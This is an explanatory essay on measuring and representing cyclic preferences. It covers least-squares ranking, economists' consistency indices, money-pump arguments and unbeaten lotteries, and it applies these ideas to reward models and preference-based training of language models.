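The squares of the stated strengths add up to the squares of the fitted differences plus the squares of the residuals, as in Pythagoras's theorem. In the 3, 2, 1 case, the total is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, of which the fitted differences account for 2 and the residuals for 12, or 86 per cent. Jiang and colleagues call the residuals' share the cyclicity ratio and use it to judge how reliable the ranking is.

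In the earlier transitive example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 1. The strengths from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, so the fit changes each comparison by 1/3. This puts A 4/3 above C, with B halfway between. The fit keeps the whole order and loses only 1/9 of the total squared strength.

We can judge whether a share is large by comparing it with the average for random answers. Suppose every strength is 1 and a coin toss decides its direction. With three options, two of the eight possible results are strict cycles and lose everything, while the other six lose 1/9, so the average loss is 1/3. With n options in k components and m comparisons, random answers lose (m − n + k)/m on average, where the numerator is the number of comparisons left to check after building a spanning tree in each component. By this standard, 86 per cent on three options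 is very bad. But 99 comparisons that connect 100 options leave nothing to check, so the loss is zero whatever the person says.

A fit with a small loss can still reverse most of the judgements. The self-torturer's 1,000 small preferences of 1 and his one large preference of 500 sum to 1,500 around their cycle, so the fit subtracts about 1.5 from each. This makes each small preference negative, so the fitted utility falls by about 0.5 from each setting to the next. The fit loses less than 1 per cent of the squared strength but reverses 1,000 of his 1,001 judgements, because squaring makes his one strong preference count for far more than all the weak ones together.

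### Triangles and longer cycles

Jiang and colleagues divide the residual into a curl part and a harmonic part. Some contradictions appear within a triangle, meaning three options that the person has compared with one another. The curl part is the closest approximation to the residual that we can get by sending some amount around each triangle and adding up the results. Anything that remains is the harmonic part, which sums to zero around every triangle but not around some longer cycle. The squared sizes of the two parts add up to the squared size of the whole residual.

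Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each by 1, and has made no other comparisons. These comparisons form no triangles, so the whole residual is harmonic. If she then compares A with C, the new comparison creates two triangles that together cover the cycle, and the harmonic part disappears whatever her answer is. So the split partly depends on which comparisons she has made.

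This makes one of their interpretations doubtful. They suggest that if the residual is mostly in triangles, the ranking is unreliable for options close together in it but sound for options far apart. For example, people's combined preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza might form a cycle, while nearly everyone prefers caviar and truffles to any of the three. But when someone has compared every pair, the whole residual is in triangles, even if her only inconsistent answer was about the best and worst options.

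Individual triangles are more informative. Jiang and colleagues take six films from Netflix's ratings and compare two films only when the same customer rated both in the same month, because average ratings drifted over the years. They divide each triangle's sum by three times the fitted gap between two of its films. A result above 1 in absolute value means that the contradiction outweighs the gap. Only two triangles exceed 1, at 3.6 and 4.1, and both include *Witness* and *October Sky*. These films have fitted scores of 0.107 and 0.111, and which one ranks higher depends on how strength is measured, so there is little reason to trust their order.

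The share lost also depends on how strength is measured. It is 0.77 when strength is the average difference in stars, but 0.30 when strength is the share of customers who preferred one film minus the share who preferred the other. With random answers about six films, the share lost would average two thirds. For ratios of stars, Jiang and colleagues report 1.15, which can't be right for a least-squares fit, because setting all the utilities equal would lose exactly 1. They may have used different weights to fit the utilities and to calculate the share lost.

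### A hundred options again

One reversed judgement among 100 options turned the whole ranking into ties under the transitive closure. The effect on a least-squares fit depends on how many pairs the woman has compared.

Suppose she has compared all 4,950 pairs, every strength is 1, and her one odd answer is that the last option beats the first. If that answer were reversed, the first option would win all 99 of its comparisons and average 0.99, and the second would average 0.97. With the odd answer, the first option wins 98 and loses one, so its average falls to 0.97. The last option's average rises by the same amount, to the level of the option above it. The top two therefore tie, the bottom two tie, and the other 96 keep their places. The first option is still 1.94 above the last because the other answers outweigh the odd one.

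If she has compared only neighbouring options, plus the last option with the first, the 100 strengths form a single cycle and sum to 100. The fit subtracts 1 from each strength, which leaves 0, so all the options tie. If her preference for the last option over the first had a strength of 2, the fit would subtract 1.01 from each strength. That would leave −0.01 between neighbours and reverse her whole ranking, because there are no other comparisons to offset the odd one.

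With all pairs compared, the odd answer raises the share lost only from 32.7 to 32.8 per cent. Most of the loss comes from scoring every preference as 1, which makes every triangle fail to close by at least 1 even in a perfect ranking. The odd answer makes 98 of the 161,700 triangles circular, and these fail to close by 3 instead. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which studies the judgements of language models, uses a measure based only on circular triangles. That measure is better when the strengths only record wins and losses, but it can't detect judgements that are transitive and still fail to close.

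### Other ways to measure the error

Least squares is a sensible choice if every answer contains a small random error. *Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) cites a standard theorem that least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased linear method when the errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance. But Xu and colleagues were working with paid online raters, some of whom grow impatient and answer at random, and a single outlier can shift a least-squares fit a lot.

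Minimising the sum of absolute errors makes the fit less sensitive to such answers. The six strengths for clerk, baker, teacher and nurse show the difference. They were consistent except for nurse over baker, where she said 2 and the other answers implied 1.

| Job | Least squares | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| clerk | 0 | 0 |
| baker | 0.75 | 1 |
| teacher | 2 | 2 |
| nurse | 2.25 | 2 |

Minimising absolute error reproduces five of the answers exactly and leaves the whole error of 1 on the sixth. Least squares changes five answers and puts nursing above teaching, although she called them equally good. Xu and colleagues recommend a compromise devised by the statistician Peter Huber, which squares small errors but counts large ones in proportion to their size. They show that this is equivalent to estimating a separate correction for each answer and penalising the total size of the corrections,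 which makes most of them zero. The answers with non-zero corrections are the suspected outliers.

In the 3, 2, 1 case, minimising absolute error doesn't give a unique fit. The residuals must sum to 6, so their absolute values total at least 6, and any split of the 6 into non-negative parts reaches this minimum. The even split from least squares is one example. Another is to put all 6 on one judgement, which has the same effect as deleting that judgement, so the ranking again depends on which one we choose.

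Discarding the fewest comparisons doesn't help either, because removing any one of the three breaks the cycle. If we discard the least total strength instead, we remove C over A, which has a strength of 1, and the order is A, B, C. This seems the most natural reading of her answers, but the method is hard to apply to long lists. Jiang and colleagues note that finding which comparisons to remove is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Least squares only requires solving a system of linear equations.

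### Fitting choices instead of ratings

When people only choose between options, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing x over y is

1/(1 + e^(−(U(x) − U(y)))).

The difference in utility is then the logarithm of the odds, the same measure of strength that Ranyard and colleagues used for Tversky's lotteries. The best utilities are those that make the observed choices most likely.

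If the strengths 3, 2 and 1 are log odds, the woman chooses A over B 95 per cent of the time, B over C 88 per cent and C over A 73 per cent. With equal numbers of choices for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit lowers each probability by the same amount, about 35 percentage points. This puts A's utility about 0.4 above B's and B's about 0.1 above C's, whereas least squares ties B with C.

If someone always follows one strict ranking, the method has no best fit, because her choices become more likely the further apart we put the utilities. A best fit does exist when her choices include a cycle among all the options, since wider gaps would then make some of her choices less likely.

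In 2022 Jan Kirchner used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a small neural network on comparisons between items in a list. The network recovered the right order even when about 10 per cent of the choices were random. When Kirchner made some of the preferences circular, it still found a reasonable ranking, but it squeezed together the utilities of the items near the loop. He found this promising, because options that people confuse may really be close in value. But utilities can also be squeezed together when a preference is clear. In the 3, 2, 1 case, least squares gives B and C the same utility, although the woman clearly preferred B. A reader told Kirchner that the decomposition behind HodgeRank could separate out the circular part of the preferences explicitly, without a neural network.

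Reward models, which score a language model's answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, commonly use Bradley–Terry too. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider a cycle of three answers in which people choose each answer over the next with probability 2/3. The log odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2, about 2.1, rather than zero, so no scores can match all three probabilities, and the best fit scores the answers equally. Dong and colleagues prove that the extra prediction error from such cycles is at least 1/18 of a weighted average of the squared cycle sums. In this example, the bound is about a third of the extra error.

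They also find that a model able to distinguish more answers may not predict people's choices better. A model that can't distinguish two answers must give them the same score, which loses information but can hide a cycle. In their experiments, a representation of intermediate size often worked best. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the reward model a separate cyclic part.

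### Adding order constraints

Least squares can reverse a preference even when the order is transitive. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 6 and A to C by 1. The cycle from A to B to C to A sums to 1 + 6 − 1 = 6, so the fit subtracts 2 from each of the three steps. This puts B 4 above C and A 3 above C, so B ranks above A.

We can prevent this by requiring that a preferred option never have the lower utility, as Armstrong's procedure for preorders does. A and B then tie, 3.5 above C, and the squared error rises from 12 to 13.5. To give A a strictly higher utility than B, someone would have to choose a minimum gap, as with Armstrong's procedure.

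Setting all utilities equal always satisfies the weak constraints. In the 3, 2, 1 case, only equal utilities do, so the constraints raise the loss from 12 units to the full 14. Utilities can satisfy the strict constraints only if the judgements are Suzumura consistent. Order constraints are therefore useful when judgements agree in direction but not in strength. If the judgements form a strict cycle, someone has to drop or relax a constraint first.

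### How economists measure inconsistency

In economics, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function can explain her purchases if and only if these revealed preferences contain no cycle of a certain kind. Real purchases usually contain at least one such cycle, so economists have developed their own measures of how serious the cycles are.

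Dean's (2015) lecture notes, *Testing for Rationality*, give an example with two shoppers who each have $10 to spend on each of two occasions. On the first, goods P and Q both cost $2, and on the second, P costs $3 and Q costs $1. On the second occasion, both shoppers buy three units of P and one of Q, which would have cost $8 on the first. On the first occasion, one shopper buys one unit of P and four of Q, which would have cost $7 on the second. The other buys two of P and three of Q, which would have cost $9. Each shopper has therefore chosen each of their two bundles when they could have bought the other for less.

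| Measure | First shopper | Second shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Largest consistent set of purchases (Houtman–Maks index) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Largest share of each budget that removes the cycle (Afriat's index) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cheapest preference to remove | $2 | $1 |
| Total saving around the cycle (money pump) | $5 | $3 |

Afriat's index measures how much all the budgets must be shrunk, in the same proportion, until no cycle remains. It is probably the most common measure, according to the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024). But Dean notes that one severely inconsistent purchase can reduce it to zero, and that further violations no worse than the first don't change it.

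The Houtman–Maks index is less affected by one bad choice, but it gives the two shoppers the same score because it ignores the amounts of money. It also doesn't require budgets, so *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it for data where shrinking budgets would make little sense.

The money pump measure is the sum of the strengths, in dollars, around a strict cycle. In the 3, 2, 1 case it would be 6. Dean contrasts it with the cost of the cheapest removal, using a cycle of $1, $1 and $10. Removing one $1 preference breaks the cycle, but the money pump is $12. Least squares would divide the $12 equally, $4 to each preference, and so reverse both $1 preferences. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes a related minimum cost index, based on the cheapest way to break all the cycles at once. An index of 0.004 means that the removed preferences cost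 0.4 per cent on average.

None of these measures detects judgements that are transitive but whose strengths don't sum to zero around a cycle. A purchase shows that the shopper preferred one bundle to a cheaper one, but the saving she gave up doesn't measure exactly how much she preferred it. So economists look for strict cycles and don't expect these amounts to sum to zero.

Dean adds that an index means little until we know how easily the data could have revealed a contradiction. For example, someone who chooses once from each of two menus with no options in common gets a perfect score whatever she picks. Dean suggests comparing each score with the scores that random choices from the same menus would produce.

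## When should a cycle be kept, and what can represent it?

A cycle is worth keeping if the person has a reason for each comparison in it and gives the same answers after seeing them together. A function that takes two options at a time can represent it. If she has to choose from the whole cycle, no single option is best, but some lottery over the options is always unbeaten.

### The money pump

The best-known argument for removing a cycle is that a trader can exploit it. Edward uses an example from a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson and two colleagues, in which a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A. She owns A and B, and a dealer owns C. Suppose the dealer charges 10 cents for each trade.

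| Trade | She gives | She gets | She then owns | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 10 cents | C | B and C | 10 cents |
| 2 | B and 10 cents | A | A and C | 20 cents |
| 3 | C and 10 cents | B | A and B | 30 cents |

In each trade, she prefers the stamp she gets to the one she gives up, but she ends up with the stamps she started with and 30 cents less. The dealer has C again and can start over.

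Each fee must be lower than the strength of her preference for that trade. If she prefers A to B by $3, B to C by $2 and C to A by $1, the dealer can charge almost $6 per round, the sum of the strengths around the cycle.

The dealer doesn't actually need a strict cycle. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each by $1, and would buy or sell at those prices. Her order is transitive, but the cycle fails to close by $1. She starts with C and $10:

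1. She pays 99 cents to swap C for B.
2. She pays 99 cents to swap B for A.
3. She gives up A for C and $1.01, because A is worth only $1 more to her than C.

She now has C and $9.03. Her preferences over stamps and money together contain a strict cycle, although her preferences over stamps alone do not. If the strengths had a negative sum, the dealer would trade around the cycle in the opposite direction. So if strengths are prices, the money pump is an argument for closing every cycle, as Holmes required, not just removing the strict ones.

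### Can she see it coming?

A common reply is that a person who foresees the trades can decline them. Suppose she has only A, and knows that the dealer will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B, each for a small fee. She can reason backwards:

1. If she has B at the third offer, she will swap it for A.
2. At the second offer, taking B therefore means ending up with A. She prefers C to A, so she will keep C.
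3. The first offer is therefore a choice between C and A, and she takes C.

She pays one fee for something she prefers, and the pump stops.

Foresight doesn't help against a more persistent dealer. Suppose the dealer still makes three offers, but each is for whichever option she prefers to the one she has, even if she refused the previous offer.

1. At the third offer she accepts, whatever she has.
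2. Suppose she still has A at the second offer. If she refuses, she will end up with C. If she accepts C now, she will end up with B, which she prefers to C, so she accepts. The same reasoning applies if she has B or C.
3. At the first offer she has A. If she refuses, the two later trades will take her to B. If she accepts, three trades will take her back to A. She prefers A to B, so she accepts.

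She ends up with A and has paid three fees, although she knew what would happen. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a money pump of this kind in 2000.

She can still protect herself by deciding beforehand to refuse every offer and sticking to it, but then she must act against her own preferences. A person whose preferences merely have gaps can avoid this by following Thornley's policy, described earlier, of never choosing an option strictly worse than one already turned down. If the person with the cycle follows that policy, then once she has swapped A for C, she must refuse B because it is worse than A, even though she prefers B to C.

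The loss matters even though she considered every trade an improvement, because she also prefers A to A with 30 cents less. The fees add this fourth strict preference to the cycle, and she can't satisfy all four. The pump doesn't show which one to give up, although most people would probably be surer that they prefer to keep the 30 cents than they are of their preferences between the stamps.

A money pump requires a series of trades, so a person who rents one apartment and stays there for ten years is in little danger from one.

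### No best option

The lack of a best option is a more serious problem, because it arises even in a single choice. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so if all three are on offer, she would rather have something other than whatever she picks. A finite menu always has at least one option to which she prefers no other if her preferences form an incomplete preorder, but it may have none if they contain a strict cycle.

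This argument assumes that her preferences between pairs also determine her choice from all three. They may not if what she notices about an option depends on the options presented with it. If she will face all three together, we should therefore ask her about all three. If she will only ever face two at a time, we should ask about pairs, and the cycle may do no harm.

Edward describes such a case. A princess must marry one of three princes, and she will be offered a choice between two of them. She decides to pick whichever would be more likely to win a boxing match between them. Prince A has won all ten of his fights with B, B has won all ten with C, and C has won all ten with A. Her preferences form a cycle because the boxing results do. She will choose only once, between two princes, so she can't be money-pumped and never has to choose among all three. Her criterion is odd, but changing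 one of her three preferences would make her apply it wrongly.

The case also weakens the argument that preference cycles are a kind of inconsistency. Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that finding cycles in his own preferences gave him much the same discomfort as finding contradictions in his beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, but the princess's three preferences all follow from one rule.

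### Cycles that people defend

Some philosophers think that more ordinary cycles can be reasonable too. Thoma defended her cycle of apartments by giving a reason for each comparison. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Larry Temkin argues that which factors matter when comparing two outcomes may depend on which two they are, so "better than, all things considered" may not be transitive. One of his examples starts with a period of terrible pain. A slightly milder pain that lasts much longer seems worse, and an even milder, much longer pain seems worse than that. After enough steps the pain is no more than a mosquito bite, and a very long life with mosquito bites seems better than one with the terrible pain.

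*Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) uses non-linear "differential utility functions" to argue that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. Non-linear functions of differences also produced the cycles in Tversky's model.

Quinn thought the self-torturer's preferences were understandable as they stood. He advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it, even though the self-torturer will prefer the next setting when he gets there. His preferences remain cyclic under this plan, but they no longer determine every choice.

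These examples are fairly convincing evidence that someone can have a good reason for each comparison in a cycle, but they are less convincing as a guide to choosing. Thoma still has to rent one apartment, and whichever she rents, she has reason to prefer another. Edward adds that it may still be useful to model rational people as having no preference cycles.

### What caused the cycle?

Whether to keep a cycle should depend mostly on where it came from.

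| Cause | Evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| random error | her answers change when we repeat the questions | ask more often and average |
| an overlooked attribute | she changes an answer when we point the attribute out | ask again |
| a stable way of comparing | she repeats the answers and can explain them | keep the cycle in a richer model |
| several people's answers | the cycle disappears within each person's answers | decide how to weigh the people |

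The right remedy depends on what causes the cycle. Suppose a renter prefers a large apartment to a small one because she missed the line about the large one's 60-minute commute. She may miss it every time, so averaging her answers would only make us more confident in the mistake, while pointing out the commute would fix it. But pointing out the cycle to the princess would change nothing, because the boxing records support her preferences.

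The response-time method of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can rule out the first cause, random error, as the explanation for a cycle, but it can't show whether the person would stand by the cycle on reflection.

If we know the cycles come from mistakes, we can try to infer the preferences behind them. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, lists some sensible properties for such an inference and proves that only one rule has them all. He applies it to several models of non-transitive preference, including one based on regret. Whether regret is a mistake is debatable, since someone who knows she will mind missing a large prize may want to take that into account when she chooses.

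A reader of Kirchner's experiment doubted more generally that approximating inconsistent preferences with a utility function was the right aim, and found the idea "kind of scary" where the preferences were highly inconsistent. The reader suggested that perhaps an AI system should instead point out the inconsistencies and ask people to resolve them. Kirchner agreed. He said another option was to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but noted that nobody can compute this.

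The same reader pointed out that a best approximation always exists, however inconsistent the answers are. This makes the worry more pressing, because a fitting method will return a result even when there is nothing to fit, so someone has to check the residual. When the strengths around a cycle were 3, 2 and 1, the fit lost so much of them that it would be hard to call the result a summary of what she wants.

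### A function of two options

To keep the cycle, we can replace the utility function with a function v(x, y) that gives the strength of her preference for x over y. The only requirement is that v(x, y) = −v(y, x). She prefers x to y if v(x, y) is positive, and is indifferent if it is zero. For the cycle above, v(A, B) = 3, v(B, C) = 2 and v(C, A) = 1, which preserves all three preferences and their strengths.

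As proved earlier, v(x, y) can be written as U(x) − U(y) exactly when every cycle closes, so a utility function represents only this special case. When some cycle does not close, v is the sum of the utility differences from the least-squares fit and a residual, which is lost if only the fit is kept.

For a finite list of options, such a function always exists if she has compared every pair, since we can write down her answers. Existence is harder to establish when there are infinitely many options, such as bundles of goods that can vary continuously. In 1974 Wayne Shafer proved that every complete preference over such bundles, transitive or not, has a continuous function v if the preference is continuous and strictly convex. Continuity means roughly that tiny changes to two bundles don't suddenly reverse a strict preference. Strict convexity means roughly that when two different bundles are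 about equally good, she prefers a mixture of them to either one. Shafer's theorem guarantees only that v has the right sign. The size of v may not reflect the strength of her preference unless we have measured strength separately.

A utility function for 100 options needs only 99 differences, but v needs 4,950 numbers, one for each pair. And since v can take any value for any pair, we can't use her answers so far to predict her answer for the next pair. Regret theory, salience theory and Tversky's model all avoid both problems by assuming a particular formula for v.

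### A lottery that nothing beats

The economist Peter Fishburn developed a version of v for lotteries in the 1980s, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Germain Kreweras had proposed the idea in 1961. Suppose lottery p gives option x with probability p(x), and lottery q gives option y with probability q(y). The strength of her preference for p over q is

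V(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) v(x, y),

where the sum covers every pair of an option x from p and an option y from q. In other words, we draw one option from each lottery and take the average strength of her preference between them. "Skew-symmetric" means that swapping the lotteries changes the sign, and "bilinear" means that V averages over the probabilities in each lottery. If v(x, y) = U(x) − U(y), the formula reduces to the average utility of p minus the average utility of q, which is ordinary expected utility.

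If she must choose from A, B and C, with strengths of 3, 2 and 1 as before, each option loses to another. She could instead use a lottery that gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2.

| Compared with | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0 | −3 × 1/6 = −1/2 | 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 0 |
| B for certain | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 0 | −2 × 1/2 = −1 | 0 |
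| C for certain | −1 × 1/3 = −1/3 | 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery ties with each option. Since V averages over probabilities, the lottery also ties with every other lottery, so nothing beats it. It is the only such lottery for these strengths. Each option's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. She prefers A to B by 3, so C gets 3/6.

This result differs from the least-squares fit, which ranked A first and tied B with C. C is the most likely outcome here because it is the only option that beats A.

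An unbeaten lottery exists for any finite set of options and any v. This follows from a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the player with the worse option pays the other the strength of the preference between them. The rules are the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then guarantees a lottery over the options that never loses on average. In rock, paper, scissors, this lottery gives each option a probability of one third. If one option beats all the others, the lottery gives it a probability of 1.

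The lottery also handles duplicates better than least squares. Suppose we add an exact copy of C and compare every pair. In the least-squares fit, A and B tie, and with a second copy B overtakes A, although nothing about A or B has changed. In the unbeaten lottery, A keeps its 1/3 and B its 1/6, while C and its copies share the remaining 1/2. This would have answered part of Holmes's worry about dividing up the world too finely.

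But the lottery helps only until the draw. If it gives her A, she will still prefer C, and the stamp dealer can still make her an offer. The probabilities also depend on how strong her preferences are, so we can't calculate them if she has only said which option she prefers in each pair. And she may not accept that averaging strengths is the right way to compare lotteries.

A multi-utility representation can't represent a strict cycle, however many functions it uses, because it always represents a preorder. Adding functions can leave more pairs unranked, but the relation remains transitive. To represent a strict cycle with several functions, we would have to replace the requirement that they all agree with another rule, such as a majority vote.

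### Training language models

A language model gives each possible response a probability, so it is already a lottery over responses. Some researchers have therefore tried to train models towards an unbeaten lottery instead of the highest Bradley–Terry score.

Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as Nash learning from human feedback. They first train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then look for a policy, meaning a probability for each response to each prompt, that no other policy beats on average. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, contrast this with maximising a score. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, maximising a score puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response and ignores minority preferences.

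In practice, Nash learning also includes such a penalty. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that, with this penalty, Nash learning gives the same result as ordinary reward-based training if the strengths are differences between scores. The paper also criticises Nash learning as pessimistic, because it optimises against the worst possible opponent. In the paper's alternative, the model starts from one response and repeatedly samples another, favouring those that people would prefer to the current one.

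We can compare the methods using the strengths 3, 2 and 1 and the penalty in Koriyama and Liang's formulas. We assume that A, B and C are three responses the starting model gives equally often.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength used as a score | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Repeated sampling | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| Nash learning with the penalty | 44% | 20% | 37% |
| Unbeaten lottery, no penalty | 33% | 17% | 50% |

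The percentages are rounded. Unlike the other methods, the score can't distinguish B from C. Koriyama and Liang prove that repeated sampling and Nash learning nearly agree when the cyclic part of the strengths is small. In this example the cyclic part is large, and the two methods differ noticeably.

All these methods except the first need a strength for every pair of responses. Running a large model on each pair is slow, so Zhang and colleagues designed the general preference model, which gives each response a short list of numbers instead. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to skew-symmetric bilinear utility. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a clock face, and it beats any response less than half a turn ahead of it. Points at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock therefore form a cycle. Larger versions add up the results from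 several clock faces.

The measured results are mixed. Umer and colleagues tested two training methods, each with two sizes of preference model, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. In all four comparisons, replacing Bradley–Terry scores with the general preference model lowered the length-corrected win rate, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The uncorrected win rate rose, but the answers also became longer.

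Umer and colleagues' own method does much better, reaching a corrected win rate of 56.5 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for a similar method that uses Bradley–Terry scores. But this is weak evidence that representing cycles helps. On each clock face, the method averages a response's results against the others in its group, so three responses in an even cycle would all average zero. The gain may instead come from scoring several aspects of quality separately and from a control that stops training from exploiting only one of them.

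### A separate cyclic part

A single clock face can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. All the responses it beats would have to lie within half a turn of it, and points within half a turn can't form a cycle. In May 2026 *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposed a model that adds an ordinary score to the clock faces:

v(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic part.

A response with a high enough score r then beats every response in the cycle. Two clock faces could also solve the problem, but in the researchers' tests the model with a separate score learned faster and became more accurate.

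Those tests used artificial cycles. The researchers took three responses already rated for several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, and compared each pair on a different quality. They then added a fourth response that was better than the other three on all of these qualities. The tests show that the model can learn a cycle when there is one, but they don't show that people's judgements of responses contain many cycles.

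On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick out good answers from a set, the gains were small:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best general preference model | Score plus cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The researchers emphasise the category for questions with several correct answers, where the Llama version scored 74.51 per cent against 73.53 for Bradley–Terry. All the percentages in this category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference appears to be one question. Removing one of the model's design constraints in a larger version raised its overall score by 0.58 points, not much less than the 0.85 points gained over Bradley–Terry. The benchmark doesn't directly test cycles, because a single score for each answer is enough to rank good answers above bad ones.

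The researchers also used the model to train a language model over three rounds. The trained model had a win rate of 46.8 per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another language model judges answers to difficult prompts. The same base model reached 42.1 per cent when trained with the general preference model and 40.9 per cent with Bradley–Terry. But the researchers' formula emphasises the ordinary score early on, giving the cyclic part no weight in the first round and only 42 per cent of its full weight in the third. The cyclic part also probably contains some of the ranking. It would be purely cyclic if the points on the clock face averaged out to the centre, but the researchers found that they don't.

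### One annotator or many?

None of these results shows that individual annotators have cyclic preferences. In Dong and colleagues' theory, every annotator has a utility function, and cycles appear only in the pooled answers. The artificial cycles in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* come from switching between qualities. One person might do this, but no annotator made those three judgements together.

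When the preferences come from a pool of annotators, an unbeaten lottery is a compromise between people who disagree, much like the result of a voting rule. For one person, the same lottery is a guess about what she would accept when her own comparisons don't settle the matter. She might reasonably prefer to think for longer rather than have the choice made at random.

Pairwise comparisons alone may not be enough to tell which case we are in. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the different types of annotator in a pool requires rankings of three or more responses. Developers who want to know whose cycles they are modelling would therefore have to ask annotators for these longer rankings and record who gave each one.
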